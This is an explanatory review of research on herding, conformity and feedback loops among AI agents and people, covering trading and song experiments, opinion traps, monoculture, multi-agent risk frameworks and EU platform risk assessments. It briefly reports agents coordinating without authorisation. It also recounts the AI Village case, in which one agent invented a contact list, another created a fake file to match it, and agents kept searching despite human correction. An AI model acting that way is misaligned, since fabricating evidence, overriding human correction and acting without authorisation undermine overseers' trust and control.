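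The reasoning models in the study were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. Developers have since released stronger models, so if the trend continues, the averages overstate how much the best current models would herd on this task. But Hashemi and colleagues found that models that herded less did not correct themselves more reliably.

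They treat the human results as a rough benchmark because the two tasks differed in several ways. People listened to songs by real bands, sampled as many as they wanted and downloaded some, whereas agents read the lyrics of generated songs, always sampled four and made recommendations. Only a new experiment in which people do exactly what the agents did could rule out these differences as the cause of any gap between the human and agent results.

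Each population also ran on a single model, and its agents could not talk to one another. Communication could reduce or increase herding. Hashemi and colleagues cite one study in which debate between models made their answers more accurate and another in which agents gave up correct answers during debate. Outside such experiments, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents under test had coordinated without authorisation.

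### Agents that ignored the market

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found less herding among AI agents than among people. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran with 32 finance professionals in London. Groups of eight trade an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy or sell at the current price or do nothing.

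A price that responds to trades can remove the reason to herd. Suppose the first two traders buy. If the price fully reflects what their purchases reveal, it rises from 50 to 70 and then to 84. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70, because her signal cancels one of the two good signals behind those purchases. She should therefore sell, as her signal suggests. But if the price stays at 50, she should buy despite her signal, as in the information cascade from the first section.

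The researchers also used a version in which the price moves only slightly after each trade, because the market maker who sets it doubts that traders have any private information. Herding can be profitable in this version too. The table compares the professionals with the average of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
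| **Price fully reflects earlier trades** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Price moves only slightly** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, traders followed one signal but did nothing on the other, or did not trade at all. All of the agents' trades in the second row went against the crowd.

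Following one's own signal, which Hansen and Lee call rational, was sometimes a mistake. When the price moved only slightly, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the agents' decisions, but they never herded. The reasons they gave show that in nearly two thirds of cases they mistakenly calculated the asset's value from the signal alone, as 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad signal was willing to buy at 15.52 because that was less than 30, even though the price was low because four earlier traders had sold.

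Agents did herd when the prompt stated that herding was optimal. When price movements were small, they then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that tunes its agents for profit might therefore introduce herding that the original model did not show.

Agents that disregard other traders can still make correlated decisions. In a real market, copies of one model may receive the same news and reach the same conclusion, whereas the experiment gave each trader a separate random signal. Hansen and Lee do not examine this kind of monoculture. They suggest that AI might make traders' reactions more varied, but testing this would have required giving the agents shared information. The four models are also old by current standards.

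### Why the two tasks gave opposite results

Something other than a rising price must have kept the agents from herding, because they followed their own signal in more than 99% of decisions when Hansen and Lee fixed the price. A rising price would otherwise be an obvious explanation, since a popular asset becomes more expensive to buy, while a popular song does not become more expensive to recommend.

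The difference in the agents' private information is a more likely explanation. The trading prompt gave each agent a signal with a stated accuracy, from which it could calculate a value. An agent choosing four of 48 unfamiliar titles could rely on little besides its persona's tastes and the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. They also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answer. The freight simulation from the previous section also fits this pattern. Its agents could compare prices and reliability scores, and Ezaki and colleagues found no clear effect from showing them each carrier's popularity too.

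Cultural associations with popularity may matter too. A popular song may well be good, but investors often take a surge of interest in a stock as a warning that it is overpriced. In an experiment that Garcia (2026) presented at a workshop, AI investors bought 45% less of a stock after it went viral, whereas human investors tend to buy more of stocks that suddenly attract attention.

The studies also define herding differently. Hansen and Lee count a decision as herding only if an agent would follow the majority whichever signal it received. A weaker tendency to follow others would not show up in their figures. It could grow into a large effect over 720 turns, but their sessions lasted eight trades, or 20 in an extended version.

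The studies have no model in common, so none of these explanations is certain. Researchers could test them by giving the same models both tasks and varying one feature at a time. For instance, they could give agents in the song task a private score for each song and tell them how accurate it is, or replace the signal in the trading task with a vague rumour.

### Conventions without a leader

Agents can also converge without seeing a running total of other agents' choices. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. The two agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent knew only the results of its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name. An agent that succeeds with a name tends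 to use it again, which makes its next partner more likely to adopt it.

Some names won more often than others, even when agents with no history showed no preference between them. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. An agent may, for example, abandon one name slightly more readily than another after a failed match. This difference would not show up in a test of the agent's first choice, but over many encounters it could determine which name wins.

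The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. If this committed minority was large enough, it could overturn an established convention. Similarly, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention among people playing a comparable game.

### Conformity against an agent's own preference

In the naming game, no name was better than any other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked whether a group can settle on an opinion that its members would otherwise reject. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels and pizza versus pasta. In a typical run, they repeatedly picked one of 50 agents at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported.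 Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion.

A single formula described nearly all of the models and topics:

chance of choosing the preferred opinion = ½ + ½ × tanh(β × (*m* + *h*)).

Here *m* is the share of agents who hold the preferred opinion minus the share who hold the other one, and *h* is the strength of the model's own preference. The number β measures conformity, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the model has no preference (*h* = 0), a small lead for one opinion shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1.

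When β is above 1, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members don't prefer. The table shows two invented models with the same conformity (β = 2) but slightly different preferences. In both cases, 90% of the agents start with the non-preferred opinion.

| | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the preferred opinion when the others are evenly split | 69% | 77% |
| Agents holding it at the start | 10% | 10% |
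| Agents holding it in the long run | 6% | 99% |

Tested one agent at a time, these models would differ only modestly, but a group of one model stays trapped while a group of the other recovers. For β = 2, the dividing line between these outcomes is where agents choose their preferred option about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. In the copying model above, by contrast, every group eventually recovers.

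Temporary pressure can also push a group into the trap. In the example with *h* = 0.2, if most of 50 agents hold the preferred opinion, the formula predicts that adding about 20 stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, is enough to flip the group. The group stays flipped after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues observed this effect in an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, where 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the majority opinion of 50 others on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex. On energy sources, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

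Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could become trapped on more than 60% of the topics, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group misaligned, but they mean only that it opposes the choice it would make from an even start. For example, a group that would choose pizza from an even start but is stuck on pasta would count as misaligned. The agents saw opinions without reasons, and small changes in the prompt affected whether groups could become trapped on some topics. The study included no human groups, so it cannot establish whether people would get trapped more or less often.

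De Marzo and colleagues also summarise *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which found that interaction can strengthen, weaken or reverse the biases of individual agents.

The finding by De Marzo and colleagues that larger models conform more seems to contradict the trend in the song experiment. Reasoning may explain the difference, because they switched it off or kept it to a minimum in the models that offered it, while most of the models that herded least in the song experiment were reasoning models. Both studies tested Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, which don't have a separate reasoning mode, and in both the larger model followed other agents more closely.

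### When agents need to differ

Agents that share a model may agree even if they can't observe one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another was offered a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third was offered one for differing. People received money, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

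| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The agents adjusted to the reward, but when they needed to give different answers, copies of one model still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy of avoiding obvious answers. However, two copies that both reject Paris and look for an obscure city may choose the same one because they reason the same way.

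Identical agents need randomness to avoid making the same choice. Two players who each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will match about 4% of the time. Two copies of a program with no randomness will match every time if they get the same prompt. Ballestero and colleagues reduced collisions by telling models to list many valid answers and then choose one at random. Increasing the randomness of the models' output also helped, but people did better than the models even at extreme settings. Agreement varied by model, from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

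This experiment has no feedback loop, because each agent answers without learning what its partner chose. It shows how similar agents' answers can be before any feedback begins. In a task such as choosing a road or a freight carrier, agents would then crowd together more than people in the first round. Using different models reduced collisions by two thirds here, unlike in the freight simulation, where every model could rate the same carrier best.

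### Human-AI and AI-only loops compared

People in Music Lab and the trading experiment influenced one another without an AI system, so these studies don't show directly how people behave in a loop with one. The following table combines their results with those from earlier sections. "Measured" means a study recorded the result, sometimes only in a narrow task. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the systems work but has not been tested directly.

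| Feature | People and an AI system | AI agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of members | People vary more than agents. **Measured:** two people matched 14% of the time with no reward for it. | Agents on one model vary little. **Measured:** two copies matched 58% of the time. |
| Private information | People know things from outside the system. **Inferred.** | Agents have only what their training, prompts and tools provide. **Inferred.** When given a private signal, they used it more than people did. **Measured** in trading. |
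| Speed | Each turn waits for a person, and retraining can take months. **Inferred.** | No turn waits for a person. **Measured** for trading programs, **inferred** for language-model agents. |
| Memory | People carry over what they learn from an AI system. **Measured** over 300 trials in the faces task. | A group can keep an opinion even if its agents remember nothing. **Measured** by De Marzo and colleagues. |
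| Ability to leave | People can stop using a system or consult another source. **Inferred.** | Agents usually continue until a person or program stops them. **Inferred.** |
| Means of correction | People's own judgement can correct a herd. **Measured** in 15 of 16 Music Lab worlds, **inferred** for loops with an AI system. | Agents' own judgement corrected song choices unreliably. **Measured.** Prices and capacity limits spread out freight choices. **Measured** in a simulation. |

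In these models, a loop's outcome depends on the number of turns and not on how long each one takes, but speed does affect whether anyone can intervene. If an agent acts every second, 720 turns take 12 minutes. They take 12 hours if a person acts every minute, so an operator has far more time to notice a false favourite and hide the counts.

Being able to leave a system may protect people without correcting the system. If everyone who dislikes a recommender's suggestions stops using it, its new data comes only from people who accept them, and the next version learns from an even narrower group. AI agents can rarely leave, but an operator can change or shut down all the copies of a model at once. A population of agents that shares one model may therefore be less likely to correct itself, but easier for an operator to correct once someone notices the problem.

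## How risk analyses model the two kinds of loop

How a company or regulator describes the people or agents in a feedback loop limits which risks it can anticipate. Researchers who analyse multi-agent AI systems usually model how the agents adapt to one another but pay less attention to how people adapt. Those who assess online platforms focus on people but rarely model how they influence one another.

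### Three ways to represent a population

The simplest approach assumes fixed users, who behave the same way whatever the system does. An analyst can then test the system on a standard set of cases. A second approach uses a response curve, which gives people's reaction to each possible output. The distribution map in performative prediction is such a curve for a whole population. This approach allows for a feedback loop, but the curve itself stays the same. The third approach models people as adapting and influencing one another, so their reaction to the same output changes with their experience and what others do.

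A model with a fixed response curve can predict the wrong outcome when people work around a change. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. If users had kept searching as before, fewer would have found this content. Matias and Wright report that the people promoting it instead adapted to the restriction and gained popularity.

### AI agents as a dynamical system

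*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the broadest analysis of loops among AI agents. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals and their designers' intentions. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market.

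They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents have private information, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour.
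- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that nobody can withdraw.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** interacting agents create new opportunities for attack.

Hammond and colleagues describe destabilising dynamics by treating a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how variables change over time. If the agents don't adapt, their strategies are fixed, and the variables are their actions and the state of their environment. If they do adapt, their strategies are also variables, which change according to a learning rule.

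Adaptive agents can keep repeating the same sequence of choices even when each one learns sensibly. Suppose one agent gains by taking the same road as another, while the other gains by taking a different road. In each round, both choose the best reply to the other's last move. If both start on road A, the second agent moves to B, the first follows it there, the second returns to A, and the first follows again. After four rounds both are back on A, and the cycle repeats forever. Either agent would settle after at most one move if its opponent never switched roads.

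Hammond and colleagues give a similar example with Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it always finds the best strategy, but several agents can cycle through strategies without settling on one. This can defeat the purpose of a market's rules. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, automated bidders could fail to settle on honest bids even though the auctions were designed to make honest bidding the best strategy.

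Agents' behaviour can also become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result later. In a textbook example, a number *x* between 0 and 1 changes each round to 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 become 0.04 and 0.62 after ten rounds. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, but they knew of no example among the frontier AI systems of the time.

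In a phase transition, a small change in conditions causes an abrupt change in a group's behaviour. The two invented models in the previous section illustrate this, since a slight difference in their preferences left one group trapped and let the other recover. Hammond and colleagues cite a case in which changing how often learning agents try new actions changes the number of stable outcomes. They acknowledge that most of this research uses small, abstract games and simple learning rules, so it shows what could happen among language-model agents but not how likely it is.

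A person could be one of the adaptive agents in these equations. But in Hammond and colleagues' account of destabilising dynamics, it is mainly machines that change their strategies, and people mostly oversee them. In their discussion of the flash crash, for instance, the main concern is that trading programs act too fast for people to intervene. A user who stops trusting an AI adviser after a loss would also change the loop, so an analyst would need to add a rule for how that trust changes.

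### Two routes to false consensus

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower case, in which one organisation controls every agent. It identifies six failure modes. Two of them are monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. The others are errors that cascade from agent to agent, communication failures, wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want, and individual goals that lead to a poor collective result.

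A follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. It treats monoculture and conformity as two routes to false consensus, a failure in which agents agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it.

The first route, a shared model or shared training data, needs no feedback. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The second route is a positive feedback loop. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and the models may defer to other agents in the same way. Each agent that switches to the majority answer adds to the pressure on the rest.

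Recording the agents' answers before and after they communicate would help separate the two routes. Suppose four out of five agents give the same wrong answer before they see one another's. Hiding the answers would not help, because the majority is already wrong. If instead only one agent is wrong at first and three more switch to its answer during discussion, a vote taken before the discussion would have been right. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of blind voting, along with a wider mix of models and prompts.

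Risk analyses also describe a slower loop through shared files. In 2025, several AI agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, the Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from several companies.

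In both analyses, Reid and colleagues focus on interactions between agents. People appear mainly as those who own agents, supervise them or approve their actions. The 2026 framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks. These findings concern people's ability to stop a loop more than their part in sustaining one.

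### Assessments centred on people

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. Operators must do this at least once a year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The assessment must cover risks from a service's design, its algorithms and the way people use it, including effects on elections, public debate and mental health. Operators must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as testing and changing their recommenders.

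This wording is broad enough to include feedback loops, but it doesn't specify how companies should model them. CMPF, a European research centre on media pluralism, points out that the law also doesn't define systemic risk. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* calls the assessments unknown territory for companies, academics and regulators.

A report by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, summarises risks identified by 25 services and by outside groups. Recommenders appear throughout as a risk factor. For example, an association of fact-checkers told the Board that platforms reward divisive posts with revenue and that recommenders then amplify them. This describes a response curve in words, in which a recommender shows more of some content, people react to it, and harm follows. Nobody in these examples estimates how strong the reaction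 is or how it changes when users copy one another.

The Board lists many safeguards but doesn't yet identify any as best practice. The civil-society groups Liberties and EPD found little data in companies' reports on whether their safeguards worked. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the Board to examine companies' assessments critically and draw on independent research. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that the latest reports and audits still don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

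The European Commission has nevertheless used the law against a specific loop. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of its feed. TikTok uses viewing time and likes to choose similar videos, so someone who often watches videos about weight loss may receive more of them. The Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal, which would remove one way that users' behaviour feeds back into their recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The loop in this case runs between the feed and each user separately, and doesn't depend on users influencing one another.

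The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks that developers must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations. The code also lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems as tendencies to consider. But its evaluations centre on the developer's own model, so they are better suited to finding how a model can affect people than how the two affect each other over time.

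Financial authorities have paid more attention to collective behaviour. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) how firms might take similar positions and then act alike under stress, making a shock worse. Both assessments are largely qualitative. They include feedback through prices, but they mainly cover the behaviour of firms, with less on ordinary customers who copy or stop trusting an AI system.

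The table sorts these analyses by their main emphasis.

| Analysis | How it represents AI systems | How it represents people |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents adapt and influence one another | Mostly fixed, as designers and overseers |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Agents influence one another and may adapt | Mostly fixed, as owners and supervisors |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on agents | Agents interact | Overseers with limited time to react |
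| *Digital Services Act* assessments | Recommenders and chatbots as parts of a service | A response curve, usually without numbers |
| EU code of practice | Mainly one model at a time | Fixed users in standard tests, a response curve for manipulation |
| Financial authorities | Firms' systems react alike and move prices | Mostly a response curve |

Lerman argues that researchers should measure and model people and algorithms together as a dynamical process. This would extend Hammond and colleagues' approach to loops that include people, but it needs a rule for how people learn, and their learning rate isn't documented the way an algorithm's can be.

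### An investment assistant with a million users

An invented example shows how much the choice of representation matters. A million people use an AI assistant to manage their shares in one fund. Whenever the price falls by 1%, the assistant advises 50,000 of them to sell, and 40% follow the advice. Every 10,000 sellers lower the price by a further 0.4%.

An analyst who treats users as fixed would check whether the advice suits each customer at the current price. This could reveal, for example, that the assistant gives poor advice to older customers. But selling could be reasonable for each of the 50,000 people individually, and the test would miss how their sales affect everyone else.

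With a response curve, the analyst can include the price in the model. A 1% fall leads 20,000 people to sell, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. That fall leads to another of 0.64%, then one of 0.51%, and so on. The price settles after a total fall of 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%, five times the original fall.

If every ten people who follow the advice prompt three others to sell, a 1% fall produces 26,000 sellers and a further fall of 1.04%. Each fall is larger than the one before, so the slide continues until sellers run out or buyers step in. The response curve does not show this because it leaves out copying.

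Adaptation could also stop the slide. If early losses make users wary and only 30% (15,000) follow the advice, another 4,500 copy them. The further fall is 0.78%, and the slide stops. An analyst who included copying but not this loss of trust would overstate the danger.

| Representation | Further fall after a 1% fall | What the analyst would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed users | None | Any effect of users' sales on the price |
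| Response curve | 0.80% | Copying, and changes in trust |
| People who copy | 1.04% | Changes in trust |
| People who copy and become wary | 0.78% | Advice that is wrong for a particular user, and other assistants on the same model |

The most detailed representation is the hardest to use because it depends on how many people copy a seller and how quickly users lose trust. Small errors in either figure can change the conclusion from a slide that stops to one that grows.

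The same example shows what happens when a human loop becomes an AI loop. If users let the assistant trade without asking them, all 50,000 sales go through, and a 1% fall leads to a further fall of 2% even if nobody copies anyone. In the original version, the 60% of users who ignored the advice acted as a safeguard.

### What each test can detect

Tests of a single model correspond to the first row of the table. They can find bad advice and dangerous abilities, and they are easy to repeat. But Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. Similarly, an assistant's advice may be safe for any one customer but not when many customers follow it.

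Simulations can include many agents and allow their behaviour to change. Their weakness is validity, by which Reid and colleagues mean that an assessment measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and matches what happens in the real world. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and increasing exposure to possible harm in stages. In the 2026 framework, they point out that when agents belong to different companies, no single company can test the whole system. Each company can simulate the others' agents, but Reid and colleagues consider a shared test with the real agents more valid.

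A staged release tests the real system on a growing share of users, but it can falsely reassure an operator who looks only at harm. In the investment example with copying, suppose the further fall is proportional to the share of users who have the assistant.

| Share of users with the assistant | Further fall after a 1% fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.52% | 2.1% |
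| 90% | 0.94% | 16% |
| 100% | 1.04% | Keeps growing |

The total fall is still modest at 50% of full scale. But an operator who measured the further fall at 10% and 50% could predict that it would exceed 1% at full scale. Measuring the strength of the loop therefore warns the operator earlier than measuring the damage would. The prediction would be wrong if copying increased suddenly once most people had the assistant. Each stage must also last long enough for people to adapt and, if the assistant learns from them, for its developer to retrain it.

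An untreated comparison group can show whether the assistant makes people sell more, but not how it affects the price if both groups own the same fund, because the price falls for both. The feed experiments had the same interference problem, but here the market links the groups. To measure the full effect, a company would have to compare separate markets or change the assistant for everyone at different times.

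Monitoring can detect collective behaviour that is invisible in individual accounts. If each of the million users independently had a 2% chance of selling on a given day, about 20,000 would sell, and the daily number would typically vary by about 140. If instead the decisions of every pair of users had a correlation of 0.001, the typical variation would rise to about 4,400, although nobody could notice the correlation by looking at two accounts. Such a rise would show that users' decisions were correlated, but not whether the cause was public news, a shared assistant or copying. Only the last two involve the assistant or its users' influence on one another.

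### AI agents as stand-ins for people

Language models make it easy to simulate a million customers with different ages, incomes and attitudes to risk. But a simulation built from AI agents can match people's average behaviour and still predict herding wrongly, because herding depends heavily on how people differ.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the classic demonstration. Applied to investors, its example has 100 people who each sell once a certain number of others have sold. One person needs no others, the next needs one, and so on up to 99. The first person's sale triggers the second, and the selling continues until all 100 have sold. The average threshold is 49.5. If half of 100 AI stand-ins had a threshold of 49 and half had a threshold of 50, the average would be the same, but none would sell first and the simulation would show no herding. If outside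 news then made 50 of them sell, the other 50 would follow at once.

Language models' answers tend to vary less than people's. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to answer questions about social and political groups as different Americans would. Its answers averaged close to those in a national survey but varied less. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so a risk assessment that uses language models in place of people could change because a company had updated its model.

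Researchers have no simple way to correct for the difference between AI agents and people, because it doesn't always go in the same direction. AI agents herded more than people over songs and less in the trading experiment. They may also lack the experiences that change human behaviour, such as losing savings or hearing a friend's complaint, unless researchers describe those experiences in the prompt.

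Before relying on stand-ins for people, researchers could check whether the stand-ins reproduce the results of an experiment already run with people. The check should compare averages, variation between individuals and changes in behaviour over time. It should also use new material, since a model's training data may include descriptions of famous experiments. Even then, reproducing how people choose songs would be weak evidence that the stand-ins can reproduce how people choose investments. This problem is much smaller when the risk concerns a loop among AI agents, because researchers can simulate the loop with the same agents a company plans to deploy. They still face the difficulty of making the agents' environment realistic.

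### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Trading halts are best suited to fast loops among AI systems because they give people time to find out what is happening. The five-second pause in the flash crash is encouraging, but we can't tell from one case what would have happened without it. If people see a halt coming, they may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a share index fell by 5% and for the rest of the day after it fell by 7%. On 7 January, the index fell by 5%, and within about a minute of trading resuming, the fall had reached 7%. Fear of the second halt is a plausible cause of the further fall, although investors also had other reasons to sell. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of use.

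Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for other multi-agent systems, or an automatic return to earlier strategies if behaviour crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on how often each agent can act and how many resources it can use. Neither proposal is supported by evidence from large populations of language-model agents, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult. A limit on each agent may also fail if the harm comes from many agents each acting once, as in the investment example, where no customer sells more than once.

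Staggered updates could help with both kinds of loop. If half the customers receive advice first, and the assistant checks the new price before advising the rest, fewer people act on the same outdated information. The best support comes from traffic simulations, where re-routing fewer drivers at a time stopped them alternating between roads. Staggering new versions of a model also provides a comparison group, the users who still have the old version. Hammond and colleagues mention controlling whether agents update together or separately, but only as a proposal. Staggering won't stop a slow loop if every group eventually receives the same advice and reacts in the same way.

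Model diversity is mainly a safeguard against shared errors among AI agents, but the evidence for it is mixed. Using different models greatly reduced matching answers in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues but made no clear difference in the freight simulation. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong answers, which suggests that models from different companies can still share many mistakes. A company should therefore measure how often its models fail together before treating them as independent. Diversity could also help people who rely on AI advice, but it would not stop them from copying one another.

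Hiding popularity counts is the remedy for human herding with the best evidence, because researchers have tested it with random assignment, as in Music Lab. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of visible votes on a working news site. Randomly chosen new comments that were given one fake upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Users largely corrected fake downvotes, so visible counts did more harm after a fake upvote than after a fake downvote.

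Blind voting applies the same idea to AI agents, and it should help wherever the problem is conformity. But hiding a count from users or agents is not enough if the system still ranks items by it, because popular items would keep their advantage through their position on the page. Hiding counts also removes useful information when earlier choices were well informed, and it does nothing about loops that run through prices or congestion. For example, an investor who can't see how many others have sold will still see the price fall.
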